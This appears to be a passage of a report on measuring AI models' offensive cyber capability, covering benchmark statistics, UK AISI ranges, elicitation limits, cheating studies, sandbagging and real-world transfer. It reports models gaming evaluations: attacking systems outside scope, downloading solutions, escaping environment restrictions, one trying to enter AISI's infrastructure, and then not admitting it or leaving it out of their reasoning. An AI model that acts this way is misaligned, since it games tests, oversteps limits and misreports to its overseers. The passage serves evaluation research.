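The two versions of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 attempts, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. If both versions would finish half of their attempts in the long run, each would still have a 17% chance of finishing three or fewer out of ten and a 38% chance of finishing six or more.

A confidence interval gives the range of long-run success rates that fit reasonably well with an observed count. For small samples, statisticians often use a formula that the American mathematician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

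**(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With three successes in ten, p is 0.3 and the formula gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or roughly 11% to 60%. With six in ten it gives 0.572 ± 0.260, or roughly 31% to 83%.

| Model | Average steps | Attempts finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
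|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | not given here | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | not given here | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

Two models can differ in capability even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to compare the counts directly. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview completed nine of twenty attempts between them, split 3 and 6. If they were equally capable, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 37% of the time. Stronger evidence that the newer checkpoint is better comes from Cooling Tower, which the older one had failed to complete.

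A single success shows that a model can finish the range, which matters when an attacker can try repeatedly. If a model succeeds in 11% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 44%. With a 60% success rate, the chance is 99%. On a real network the attempts would not be independent, because the first failure might alert the owner.

More attempts would narrow the range. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would be 22% to 40%. UK AISI puts the cost of a full run with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so a hundred runs would cost about $8,500, which is modest for a test that governments and companies may act on. Extra attempts on the same network would not show how a model performs on a different one. They also would not correct for token limits or for cheating, which UK AISI found in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

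### AgentCyberRange

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a benchmark that includes more networks. The team built it at Fudan University in Shanghai and published it for anyone to use. Outside researchers cannot rerun The Last Ones because UK AISI has not made it public.

The benchmark splits an attack into two parts. In the first, the agent attacks 15 real web applications that contain 110 vulnerabilities. Of these, 18 were previously unknown to the public, 56 were already public, and the researchers inserted the other 36. In the second, the agent tries to spread through eight simulated company networks with 156 computers in total. Of these computers, 43 lie on an attack route and the other 113 are decoys. Some networks also include antivirus software or a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity.

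Each part has three levels of help. For the web applications, the agent first receives only an address, then also learns which pages contain flaws, and finally the type of each flaw. For the networks, it receives an entry point, then a map, and finally details of the weaknesses. Comparing the levels shows where an agent gets stuck. For example, if it does much better once it knows which page to attack, its main difficulty was finding the page.

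The scoring software requires evidence that an attack worked. For a web flaw, it might check that the agent obtained a random value from the database. It also checks that the agent attacked the right page. On the simulated networks, it looks for marker files on each computer. A marker in a protected location shows that the agent gained full control.

Liu and colleagues tested six models with their accompanying agent software. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, did best. With the least help, it exploited 16.1% of the web flaws and completed 31.7% of the network tasks on average over three runs. With the most help, it exploited 33.0% of the flaws and completed 46.3% of the tasks. Most agents improved a lot once they knew which web pages to attack. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that took two interactions to reach from the start page but only 11% of those that took six.

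Results also varied considerably between runs. Over three runs, GPT-5.5 exploited 31 different web flaws, but only 17 of them more than once. On the networks, agents wasted effort on decoys and set off traps that would have warned a real defender. After breaking into an internal wiki, they failed to search it systematically for passwords that would have opened the next system. They were better at getting past antivirus software, because they could change a blocked attack and try again.

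These percentages are not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 3 of 10 on The Last Ones. Each AgentCyberRange task has a two-hour limit, and a network task allows at most 500 steps, so a slow but capable agent may run out of time. The researchers also excluded 12 attempts in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue. The score counts only flaws on the benchmark's list, so GPT-5.5 earned no credit for finding a serious vulnerability that the researchers had not known about in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image-generation workflows. A model with a low score can therefore still find a flaw that matters more outside the benchmark than several flaws on the list.

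### The cyber time horizon

Success rates are hard to compare over several years because evaluators replace easy tasks with harder ones. UK AISI therefore also estimates a model's cyber time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, usually 80%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take.

UK AISI assigns a human completion time to every task in its narrow suite. Over a third of these times come from timing experts on the tasks, and the rest are estimates. Each model gets up to 2.5 million tokens per task. The institute uses a model's success rates on short and long tasks to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. This figure refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the model can work. The model can still fail at shorter tasks,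 because some tasks that people finish quickly are hard for models, and some that take people a long time are easy for them.

The institute then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time. If the horizon starts at H and doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

**H × 2^(t/d)**

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length before answering first appeared. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. Over two years it would grow eightfold or about 34-fold, respectively.

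The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. UK AISI also compared it with METR's measurements of software engineering tasks, which imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. The similar result from different tasks supports the estimate, though the two sets of tasks require some of the same skills.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin because they solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the suite. Six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five in every attempt, and did the same for the sixth once the institute removed the token limit.

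Results like these make the horizon hard to calculate. If a model solves one-hour tasks and fails four-hour tasks, its limit is somewhere in between. But a test on which it solves almost every task gives only a lower limit and very little evidence about where the model would start to fail. The longest task in UK AISI's suite takes 12 hours, and the institute has timed only a few people on the longest tasks. The two models clearly did much better than the earlier trends predicted, but AISI therefore could not say by how much, or whether they marked a single jump or a faster trend.

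### Assessing an open-weight model

In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI ran some of these tests on Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to make it open-weight by 27 July. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own computers. The developer can no longer withdraw the model or monitor its users, and users can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Assessors therefore have to give much more weight to the model's capability than to its safeguards at release.

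UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published their preliminary results on 23 July, four days before the planned deadline, and updated them in August. They measured capability with ExploitBench and The Last Ones, and compared Kimi K3 with the most capable American models and with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity as of June.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
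| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model ran its own code | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The 76% figure comes from The Decoder's account of the assessment. Kimi K3 could score 32% without fully exploiting any of the flaws because the benchmark gives credit for earlier milestones. It also finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 40%, so the result is much better evidence that Kimi K3 can finish the range than of how often it would.

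The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers get them with those safeguards on. In the tests, Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. A criminal might therefore get more practical help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that blocks his requests.

UK AISI and CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on a common scale of cyber capability, on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance if it were 400 points higher. The estimate for Kimi K3 is unusually uncertain because it rests on ExploitBench alone, while the other models were tested in more areas. The institutes said Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests they could run. They also listed reasons why The Last Ones provides limited evidence,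 including its lack of defenders and its deliberate attack route.

Shortly before the assessment, UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to the 16 achieved by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about five months earlier. This fits the estimate, but the comparison is based on ten runs per model on one simulated network. AISI planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3 as on the other open-weight models once its weights were public, and Moonshot later released them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

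## Whether a score captures what the model can do

Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts on The Last Ones showed that it could finish the range. A success proves that a model has an ability under the test conditions, as long as the model solved the task in the intended way. Ten failures would have shown much less, because failure proves that a model lacks an ability only if the elicitation was adequate. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, through tools, prompts, a large computing budget and the removal of refusals.

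A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if the test would usually bring that ability out. In an invented example, assessors think there is a 50% chance that a model can write a certain kind of exploit. If their test would bring out that ability 90% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 9%. If it would do so only 40% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to about 38%.

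### The argument from failure

A developer may reason that a model failed its tests and therefore lacks the capability. This argument needs five premises:

1. The model failed the tasks.
2. The tasks worked properly, and a model with the capability could have solved them.
3. The model had enough tokens, tools and attempts, and its safeguards did not get in the way.
4. The model tried to succeed.
5. The model that people will use is no more capable than the version in the test.

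A low score supports only the first premise. The April version of Mythos Preview, for example, failed Cooling Tower without reaching the industrial equipment. The premise that the model had enough tokens, tools and attempts is usually the weakest, because testers can nearly always provide more. If one of the premises is false, the model may still lack the capability, but the test hasn't shown that it does. The developer can safely conclude only that the model did not solve these tasks with this budget and these tools.

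### Budgets, tools and refusals

UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that time horizons stay measurable and comparable between models, but acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increases the estimated horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to about 14, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. The higher figure is uncertain because the longest task AISI described earlier in 2026 takes an expert 12 hours.

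A low token limit mainly affects scores on long tasks. An agent typically needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. The limit also affects estimates of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI found that, for models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

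In earlier work with Irregular, UK AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the model would reach about 35% at 100 million tokens, so even a test at 50 million would not reveal its limit.

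Weak scaffolding can also make a score understate what a model can do. A scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its work and feeds results back to it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described the model's cyber capabilities as comparable to those of its predecessors. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reported that GPT-5 doubled the performance of XBOW's automated hacking agent. XBOW sells that agent, so the size of the gain needs independent confirmation. But research cited by AISI also found that better elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

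The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the model's offensive ability as "competent but clearly bounded", based on tests with 50 of Irregular's hacking puzzles. Beam's developer also expected a stronger harness to raise the scores, so the tests put only a lower bound on the model's ability.

Refusals can make a capable model look incapable, because a scoring program that checks only for the flag records a refusal as a failure. Testers cannot reliably prevent refusals by telling the model they have permission. In a Scale Labs study of legitimate defensive requests, removing statements about authorisation reduced refusals from 21.8% to 13.7%. UK AISI disables some safety filters in its tests so that refusals do not hide what a model can do, according to its *Incident Report*.

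A model may also stop without an explicit refusal. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking puzzles. Under one set of instructions, xAI's Grok 4.20 stopped within six messages on 18 of the puzzles and often used no tools. The researchers excluded the whole run because it contained no valid attempts.

Even an adequate test can quickly go out of date. GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. A model can also improve under the same name, as Mythos Preview did between UK AISI's two rounds of testing.

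### Flawed tasks, known answers and saturated benchmarks

Flawed tasks can make a score too high or too low. CVE-Bench asks models to exploit known software vulnerabilities, and some tasks require them to make a server stop responding. On one of these, OpenAI's GPT-4o ignored the vulnerability and overwhelmed the server with endless random data. Several models used similar loopholes in the same few tasks, according to CAISI. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI reported that models had succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of the logs from the centre's internal version of the benchmark.

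A router error made UK AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, easier than intended. Models could make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). In another AISI evaluation, a configuration error made a task impossible to solve. If testers miss such an error, they record a failure that doesn't measure the model's ability.

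A model may also score well because it already knows the answer. In one second-hand account, *LLMs Keep Cheating on Benchmarks, and Testers Keep Letting Them*, a researcher tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on retired practice machines from Hack The Box, a hacking-training company. The model recognised the machines from its training data and repeated known attack paths. This is a single anecdote, but recall is hard to rule out for any public puzzle with a published solution. A score that depends on recall may be a poor guide to how the model would handle an unfamiliar system.

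A model can also find a solution during the test, even if the task appeared after the model was trained. CAISI found that GPT-5 and an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had downloaded solutions to puzzles in Cybench, the public benchmark that SaferAI used in its risk models. In another case, agents found a flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. Keeping tasks unpublished protects against models finding solutions online, but not against them finding a flag left in the test environment.

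Finally, strong models may solve almost every task in a benchmark, which evaluators call saturation. This can happen within months. Gooding noted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench by September 2026.

Some claims that a benchmark is saturated need checking. Anthropic called Cybench saturated after Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all its tasks, but Kouremetis and colleagues point out that Anthropic did not report checking those results for cheating. When they tested Opus 4.6 under their strictest instructions, it solved 17 of 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks without cheating. They allowed only one 30-minute attempt per task, so the lower score does not show that cheating produced Anthropic's result.

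### UK AISI's cheating study

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) examines cheating in AISI's own cyber tests. It counts a model as cheating if the model breaks a task's rules or goes outside its scope to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut. Hacking the intended target is allowed, since that is what the test measures. The definition does not require intent to deceive, and nobody prompted the models to cheat.

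*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the study covered five models, with 475 runs each. Another language model read the full record of each run and flagged cheating attempts. UK AISI had adjusted this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases people had found. It could still miss cases, so AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds. The percentages below come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and all the counts except GPT-5.4's are calculated from them.

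| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 37 | 7.8% |

Differences between neighbouring models in the table could easily be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. The GPT models mostly attacked systems other than the target or searched the internet for solutions, while the Claude models tended to bypass the restrictions of their test environment. During the impossible task, one model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure.

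When UK AISI asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models did not consistently admit to cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may reflect a genuine misunderstanding.

The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of prohibited actions in 40%. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. UK AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

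These rates do not measure how much cheating inflates scores, because many attempts to cheat fail. UK AISI says it manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, none of those results includes a successful cheat. It also notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How rescoring changes a result

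Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode directly measured the effect of cheating on scores. They gave each model one attempt at each of the 23 Cybench puzzles under three sets of instructions. One set did not mention cheating, another prohibited it, and the strictest listed prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure. A language model and a pattern-matching program checked every transcript, and a person resolved the remaining disagreements.

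Without a rule against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average. Counting only passes without any cheating attempt lowered the average to 26.1%, and it affected some models much more than others. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both passed 10 puzzles, but GPT-5.4 passed only 2 without a cheating attempt, compared with Gemini's 9.

| Model | All passes, no rule | Clean passes, no rule | Clean passes, cheating prohibited | Clean passes, strictest rule |
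|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |

Rescoring cheated passes as failures corrects an inflated result but can make a model look too weak. Claude Opus 4.8 solved only 8 puzzles without cheating when it had no instructions about cheating, but 20 when the researchers prohibited it. Evidently, it could solve many of the puzzles it had cheated on and took a shortcut because one was available. A cheated pass therefore doesn't show whether the model has the skill.

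The score also depends on how testers treat cheating. GPT-5.4 originally scored 10 out of 23, or 43%. If cheated passes count as failures, its score falls to 9%. If testers discard all 13 runs in which it tried to cheat, it solved 2 of the remaining 10, or 20%. When cheating was prohibited, it solved 39% of the puzzles cleanly. This last figure is the best evidence of what GPT-5.4 can do by itself, because it attempted every puzzle and the researchers counted only clean solutions.

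The study's 26.1% figure is better evidence of contamination than of misconduct, because models that had received no rule against web searches were not disobeying anyone when they looked for solutions. Each model tried each puzzle only once per set of instructions, and the researchers estimate that chance alone could change a model's total by about four puzzles. Even under the strictest rule against cheating, models tried to cheat on 8.5% of puzzles, and eight of the 22 models still passed at least one that way.

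### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside researchers reported that frontier models sometimes remarked in their written reasoning that they were being tested. OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade or reward the model. In a change log, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings, and advises readers to consider the findings on evaluation awareness too.

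A test may wrongly find that a model lacks a capability if the model is sandbagging, meaning that it deliberately performs below its ability. To do this, the model would need not only to recognise the test but also to have a reason to score low and to fail without making it obvious. Researchers have induced sandbagging in experiments, for instance by letting a model learn that developers would remove its abilities if it scored highly. These experiments show that models can underperform deliberately, but not how often they do so in ordinary cyber tests.

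A model that breaks the rules to find a flag is evidently trying to pass, so deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) is an unlikely explanation for that run. But UK AISI's findings on cheating also suggest that reading a model's reasoning is a less reliable way to detect sandbagging. If models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, they might also hold back without mentioning it.

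Assessors can compare a model's results on dangerous tasks with its results on harmless tasks that need similar skills. An unexplained gap would be a reason to investigate, although refusals could also cause it. Assessors can also briefly train the model on similar tasks. A sudden large improvement would suggest that the model already had much of the ability, whether its low score came from sandbagging or poor elicitation.

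### How assessors reduce the risk of a false negative

Assessors can run a model many times and with different token budgets. UK AISI now reports how results change with the budget and checks whether larger budgets still let the model complete harder tasks. A failure is more informative once extra tokens have stopped helping. Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, a model that succeeded in 5% of runs would cost $200 per success, which many criminals could afford.

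Testing several scaffolds helps to separate the model's limits from those of its tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which several national AI safety institutes varied the prompts and removed tools such as Python. They also checked whether agents gave up, used tools incorrectly or ignored the task. But if testers keep adjusting a scaffold until a model passes particular puzzles, they may only have fitted the scaffold to those puzzles. They should develop the scaffold on one set of tasks and measure the model's ability on another.

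Full transcripts show why a run failed and whether a success was genuine. A model that ran out of tokens just before the final step needs another run, but repeated misunderstanding of the flaw is better evidence that the model can't do the task. Few organisations can read every transcript by hand. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that UK AISI had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for behaviour it might have missed. Automated review has weaknesses too. The language model that Kouremetis and colleagues used as a judge overlooked signs of cheating in transcripts longer than 100 messages, so they added other checks.

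When doubt remains, a developer can leave a safety margin by acting before a test proves that a model has a dangerous capability. In August 2026, OpenAI strengthened its precautions for GPT-6 Astra because it could not "rule out" that the model had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. By the September release, OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet that threshold, so waiting for certainty would have left the model under weaker controls in the meantime.

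Forecasts can help assessors decide how large the margin should be and when to test again, but they can be badly wrong. UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every run it finished. A developer that had used AISI's forecast to schedule its next test would have tested too late. AISI believes even the Zero Energy results understate the models' abilities, and Help Net Security reports that better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them.

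## Whether a test result carries over to real attacks

Even a test that brings out a model's full ability takes place on a network that assessors built, under conditions they chose, so its result may not carry over to real attacks. The range result most likely to support a claim about real companies comes from Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest range. Its designers tried to make it secure, and two models still solved it in every run they completed.

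### The network and the result

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps. The range represents the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route for the agent to find. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, based on another site's summary, that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete path to the goal.

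The network has separate corporate, management and research parts. Each is its own "forest" in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, so an administrator of one part does not automatically control the others. Administrators work from a dedicated computer, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. Endpoint protection software looks for malicious activity on individual machines and can block some attacks automatically.

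The agent starts on a computer with standard hacking tools. It can reach the network but has no credentials for it, and it has no internet access. Its goal is to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research part. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and some Windows login procedures accept it in place of the password, so anyone who has this hash can control the research part's Windows systems. According to Help Net Security, the agent receives no information beyond this goal.

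| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short another run by GPT-6 Astra. Engadget reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 worth of tokens. At the median cost, the hypothetical ransomware gang with $1 million to spend could pay for almost 6,000 runs, so the cost of computing would not limit it.

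Both Astra models treated the hardened services as a research problem. They formed hypotheses about how a service worked, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. This work drew on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. The behaviour weakens the objection that models in those ranges only had to find weaknesses the designers had put there.

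GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all twelve runs, but its true success rate may be below 100%. A model that succeeds 74% of the time would still have about a 3% chance of solving the range twelve times in a row. More runs on this network would narrow that uncertainty, but not the bigger uncertainty about how the model would perform on other networks, because all twelve runs took place on one network with the same faults.

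The range may also make the difference between model generations look more abrupt than it is, because a model that gets most of the way through still counts as a failure. The improvement was large but less stark on Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges, where GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges at the highest level, "Elite". A model can therefore defeat every defence in one simulated company and still fail against most of a varied set of real products.

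### How the range differs from a real company

The router error probably helped the models most, since it gave them access to internal services from the start, including the servers that manage the network's accounts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's statement that the models had started "from a position of assumped compromise". The result therefore overstates how well they can break in from outside. It is more relevant to what happens after an employee opens a malicious attachment, since the intruder then starts inside too. AISI's own review missed the error, and real networks also contain mistakes their owners have missed. The next version of the range will have stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

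AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result overstates what an ordinary customer could do with them. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again, although OpenAI's monitoring may detect repeated attempts. Neither refusals nor monitoring would stop someone who runs an equally capable open-weight model on their own computers.

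A third condition that favoured the models was the absence of Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps passwords and hashes in an isolated part of memory. AISI turned it off, along with related protections, because it did not work well on the range's nested virtual machines. The feature makes it harder for an intruder who controls one computer to steal the credentials of people who have logged in to it. It does not protect the central account database, however, so it might have slowed the models on the way to their goal without blocking the last step.

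The computers' patches dated from before September 2026. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, so the software was at least ten weeks out of date. This too makes the range easier to attack than a network whose owner installs every update promptly. An organisation that takes months to install updates may have software as out of date as the range's, or more so.

The size and age of the network could affect the estimate in either direction. A small network gives an agent less to search and fewer ways to get lost. But Zero Energy also had no real users to deceive and no forgotten old machines, both of which give attackers openings in real companies. It also had no cloud services for managing identities, which most organisations now rely on. The UK AI Security Institute has some separate evidence about the cloud from a two-week exercise in which its staff used frontier models to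 look for configuration errors in a staging copy of its research platform. They found one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Because specialists directed the search, the exercise shows that models can help find such errors, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an agent would find and exploit them alone.

The test also had a narrow goal, which was to recover a hash rather than steal research or shut a company down, although an intruder with administrator access has already done much of what those attacks require. The models' lack of internet access partly offsets this, because a real attacker's agent could look up documentation and download tools.

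How much these differences matter depends on the target. For a bank that installs updates promptly, runs Credential Guard and has a security team, several of them make the result overstate the risk. The rural hospital from the earlier example takes a month to install patches and has nobody watching its network at night, so its network is more like the test range. An attacker would still need a way into that network and a model that doesn't refuse to help.

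### Defenders who respond

Large companies often have a security operations centre, a team that monitors alerts and can disconnect a computer or lock an account. Zero Energy had endpoint protection but no such team, and no AI system that responded in its place. This is only a partial improvement on AISI's earlier ranges, which had neither active defenders nor defensive software.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both have a perfect record on the range, where no one responds to an attack and its speed therefore doesn't matter. If a security team had a 5% chance each hour of noticing and expelling the intruder, their results would differ widely. An attack as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's best run would escape about 76% of the time, and one of its median length about 45%. GPT-6 Astra's median attack would escape only 11% of the time.

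The invented 5% is a simplification, because some steps of an attack are much noisier than others, and failed experiments may be noisier still. A model might also work more quietly, and so take longer, if it had information that someone was watching. Assessors could measure these effects by adding a security team to the range and recording when the team first notices the agent, how long it takes to respond, and how far the agent has got by then.

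Some evidence suggests that active defence can make attacks much less successful. Alias Robotics' *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026) claims that attackers' success rate fell from 100% to 0% in simulated networks when an AI defender responded. The company develops this kind of defensive AI, and it announced the result months before either Astra model came out, so the figure needs independent confirmation against stronger attackers. In the AgentCyberRange tests, agents set off traps that would have warned a real defender, which also suggests that tests without defenders overstate the risk to a well-guarded network.

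### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published its results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), written by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation and provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

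Haigh nevertheless thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British companies' networks on their own. The range result alone cannot support this conclusion. Haigh also drew on what the NCSC knows about real organisations, many of which may be less secure than Zero Energy. His argument is reasonable, because a model that can break into one network can probably break into less secure ones. But he gave no figure for the share, and a test on one network could not have supplied one.

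He also thought that defenders could detect such attacks, though detection helps only if they react in time. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to patch exposed systems within hours. He expects open-weight models to match GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they are four to six months behind. Astra was released in mid-November 2026, so they would catch up between March and May 2027. The caveat about safeguards would then matter much less.

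### Trials with human attackers

AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. The most direct way to measure this is a human uplift trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give both the same hacking task. The control group can use the internet and ordinary tools, and the other group can also use the model. The difference in success rates is the uplift for people of that skill level on that task.

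Meta ran a simpler experiment in 2024 with 62 of its own employees, half of them experienced in offensive security. Each attempted one hacking challenge with the internet alone, then a different one of similar difficulty with the internet and Meta's Llama 3 405B model. Neither the novices nor the experts did significantly better with the model. The experiment compared each participant's two attempts and had no separate control group, so practice or a difference between the challenges could have hidden or exaggerated an effect. Llama 3 was also far weaker than the models of 2026, so the result provides almost no evidence about them.

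Trials need a fair number of people to detect even a large effect. If 20% of novices succeed without a model and 40% succeed with it, researchers need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With 30 in each group, they would probably miss this difference. Skilled hackers are also expensive to recruit, and if a trial takes months, newer models may have overtaken the one it tested by the time the results are reported.

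Such a trial adds little on a range that an agent can solve alone, because a novice who starts the agent and waits will succeed as often as the agent does. On Zero Energy, with safeguards off, a beginner who would almost certainly fail by himself could therefore expect to succeed most of the time. Researchers still need trials for the work that the range leaves out, such as choosing a victim, getting past a model's refusals, gaining the first foothold, and collecting a ransom without being caught. Any of these steps could still hold a beginner back.

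AI models may help experts mainly by saving them time. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* quotes the NCSC's Paul Chichester, who says government staff now find vulnerabilities that would once have taken weeks or months to find. This suggests that the models help skilled defenders a great deal, and they may help attackers in the same way. But this is a manager's impression, not a comparison with a control group, and staff may have chosen problems that suit the models.

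### Evidence from real attacks

Evidence from real attacks avoids most of the objections to tests, because the attackers had to get past the model's safeguards and their victims had real networks and sometimes security teams. But investigators see only part of what happened, and they cannot rerun the attack without AI to measure how much it helped.

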